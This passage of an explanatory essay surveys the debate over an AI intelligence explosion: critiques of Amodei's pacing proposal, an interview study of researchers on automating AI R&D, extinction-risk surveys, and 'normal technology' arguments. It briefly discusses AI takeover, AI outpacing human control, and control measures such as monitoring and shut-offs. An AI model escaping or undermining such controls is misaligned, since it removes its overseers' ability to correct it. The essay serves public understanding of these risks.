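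The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, which could not afford to comply. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent, since Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

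A rule that makes Anthropic richer can still be a good one, so these objections don't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. But they are good reasons for somebody other than the companies to write the rules and pay the evaluators. Sacks's suggestion works only if all the leading companies stop together, and Amodei wanted government support because competition law may forbid them to coordinate. Altman disagreed about the need to wait for that support, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as saying that companies could start without new laws or an exemption from existing ones.

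Some critics thought there was no need for an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta, which had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns. His argument works for harms to the company or its customers, but it is weaker for harms to everyone else, because a company that causes a pandemic would bear only a tiny part of the damage.

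It will also be hard to persuade China to join an agreement to slow AI development when Amodei, who proposed it, wants to keep China behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

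Others complained that Amodei asked for too little. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wanted an immediate and indefinite international ban on building more powerful AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the safety standards that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". He objected that the company is still racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too.

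METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supported Amodei on one point. His forecast about the internet is much more speculative, and he gave no calculation for it. But it has a deadline, so by September 2027 people will be able to judge whether AI agents have become that capable.

### What researchers think

Krueger also co-wrote the most detailed study of what AI researchers believe about an intelligence explosion, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The team interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofit organisations. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, whether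 companies would release such systems to the public, what the risks were and what governments should do.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make all other risks worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. Six people mentioned the concentration of power, and six mentioned the loss of jobs or human relevance.

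Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would require new ideas. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 mentioned technical obstacles to explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power. Many also expected that choosing worthwhile experiments would be harder for AI than carrying them out.

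Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company staff said they had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another, and that academics were out of touch. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and some interviewees noted that companies have to impress investors. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for an AI company. We therefore can't tell from the split who is right. Company staff know more about the latest systems, but they also have more to gain if everyone believes in those systems.

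The participants disagreed about "red lines", meaning fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One said that the more precisely you define such a limit, the less it has to do with the danger you're worried about. Almost all favoured more openness about what companies are doing. Of the 20 who clearly said what they expected companies to do with their best research systems, ten expected companies to keep them to themselves and four expected a public release.

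These numbers cannot be generalised to the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk probably cared more about the subject than those who didn't. Ten participants came through personal contacts, some made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. A single author devised the categories for the answers and used Claude to sort the participants into some of them. The interviews also took place before most of the 2026 measurements.

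In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. About half thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third considered it likely.

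In the same survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These are opinions about things nobody has observed, but they show that the explosion argument is neither a fringe belief among AI researchers nor an accepted result.

### Promise or forecast?

Chan and colleagues present the explosion as a forecast, with a mechanism, obstacles and a list of things to measure. Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* reads more like a promise. It opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described existing AI tools as an early form of recursive self-improvement, and suggested that people might soon do a decade's research in a year or even a month. He expected each new wonder to become routine quickly, so that living through the singularity would feel manageable.

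By August 2026, Axios was reporting similar announcements from several AI leaders in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse spend most of their paper on the dangers, but they also imagine benefits such as much longer healthy lives and enough wealth to give everyone the lifestyle of today's billionaires.

Altman's main evidence for a "gentle" outcome is that life has changed less so far than one might expect. He may be right that people get used to almost anything, but all three chains of harm get worse as progress speeds up. He does make that outcome conditional on solving the alignment problem, which is what most worries people who fear an explosion.

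### A rapture for nerds

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some Christians believe that at the Rapture, God will lift the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison seriously in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that Moravec and Kurzweil repeated the pattern of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in which a corrupt and limited existence gives way to a perfect one and believers escape death.

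The resemblance is real, especially in Kurzweil's case, but it concerns the people who hold the belief, not whether better AI leads to faster AI research. People had long wished to fly like angels, and that didn't stop aeroplanes from working. The comparison is still a useful warning, because people who hope to live forever may be too easily convinced by an argument that they will.

Believers also use this label against one another. In an essay from early 2026, Amodei complained that some people thought about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and called for extreme action without enough evidence. Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this was an ad hominem attack, which lowers an opponent's status without answering the argument. He is right about the label, but Amodei's complaint about evidence is fair and can be made without mentioning religion.

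### A conspiracy theory

Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, argued in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, had become the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He complained that believers keep changing what the term means and when AGI will arrive, so no missed date counts against the idea. He also said they tend to think they see a truth that everyone else misses.

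Much of this criticism, too, is about the believers rather than the idea. The term "conspiracy theory", in its usual meaning, also fits poorly, since AI companies announce on their own websites that they plan to automate research. But the charge that nothing could refute the idea does address the idea itself, and it is valid against anyone who says only that an explosion will come eventually.

Proponents can answer this criticism by naming a result that would count against their claim, such as progress slowing on a fixed supply of chips once AI does the research. Companies could make that answer more convincing by publishing the data needed to check for this. As long as they redact it, as Anthropic did, outsiders have to take insiders' word, much as Heaven complains.

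### An ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a more substantial criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it, which usually takes decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

Some critics separate three things that people often confuse: better AI methods, useful products based on them, and the spread of those products through society. When factories first got electric motors, for instance, productivity hardly improved. Owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit, which took about forty years. Hospitals and banks also adopt AI slowly because mistakes there can have serious consequences and regulators oversee them.

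Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism does test the argument, mainly at the step from capable AI to a transformed world. Thorstad and Chollet instead doubt that AI would keep getting more intelligent, and Naam thinks the feedback is too weak. Narayanan and Kapoor have good historical evidence, and even Yudkowsky partly agrees with them, since he also expected regulation to hold AI back in the wider economy.

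The best reply is that the feedback loop can run inside AI companies, without adoption by hospitals or banks. These companies are the first to use their own research tools, and they can start using a better model almost as soon as it is ready. AI could therefore become far more capable before there was any sign of it in economic growth. Criminals and armies can also use AI without waiting for a regulator's approval.

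Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is not the same as power, and that people can keep control with tools they already use for other complex systems, such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can develop AI. Whether that is enough depends partly on how fast the research moves. A company that improves its safeguards after each accident can manage well if accidents are small and months apart, but not if the next model arrives before anyone understands what the last one did.
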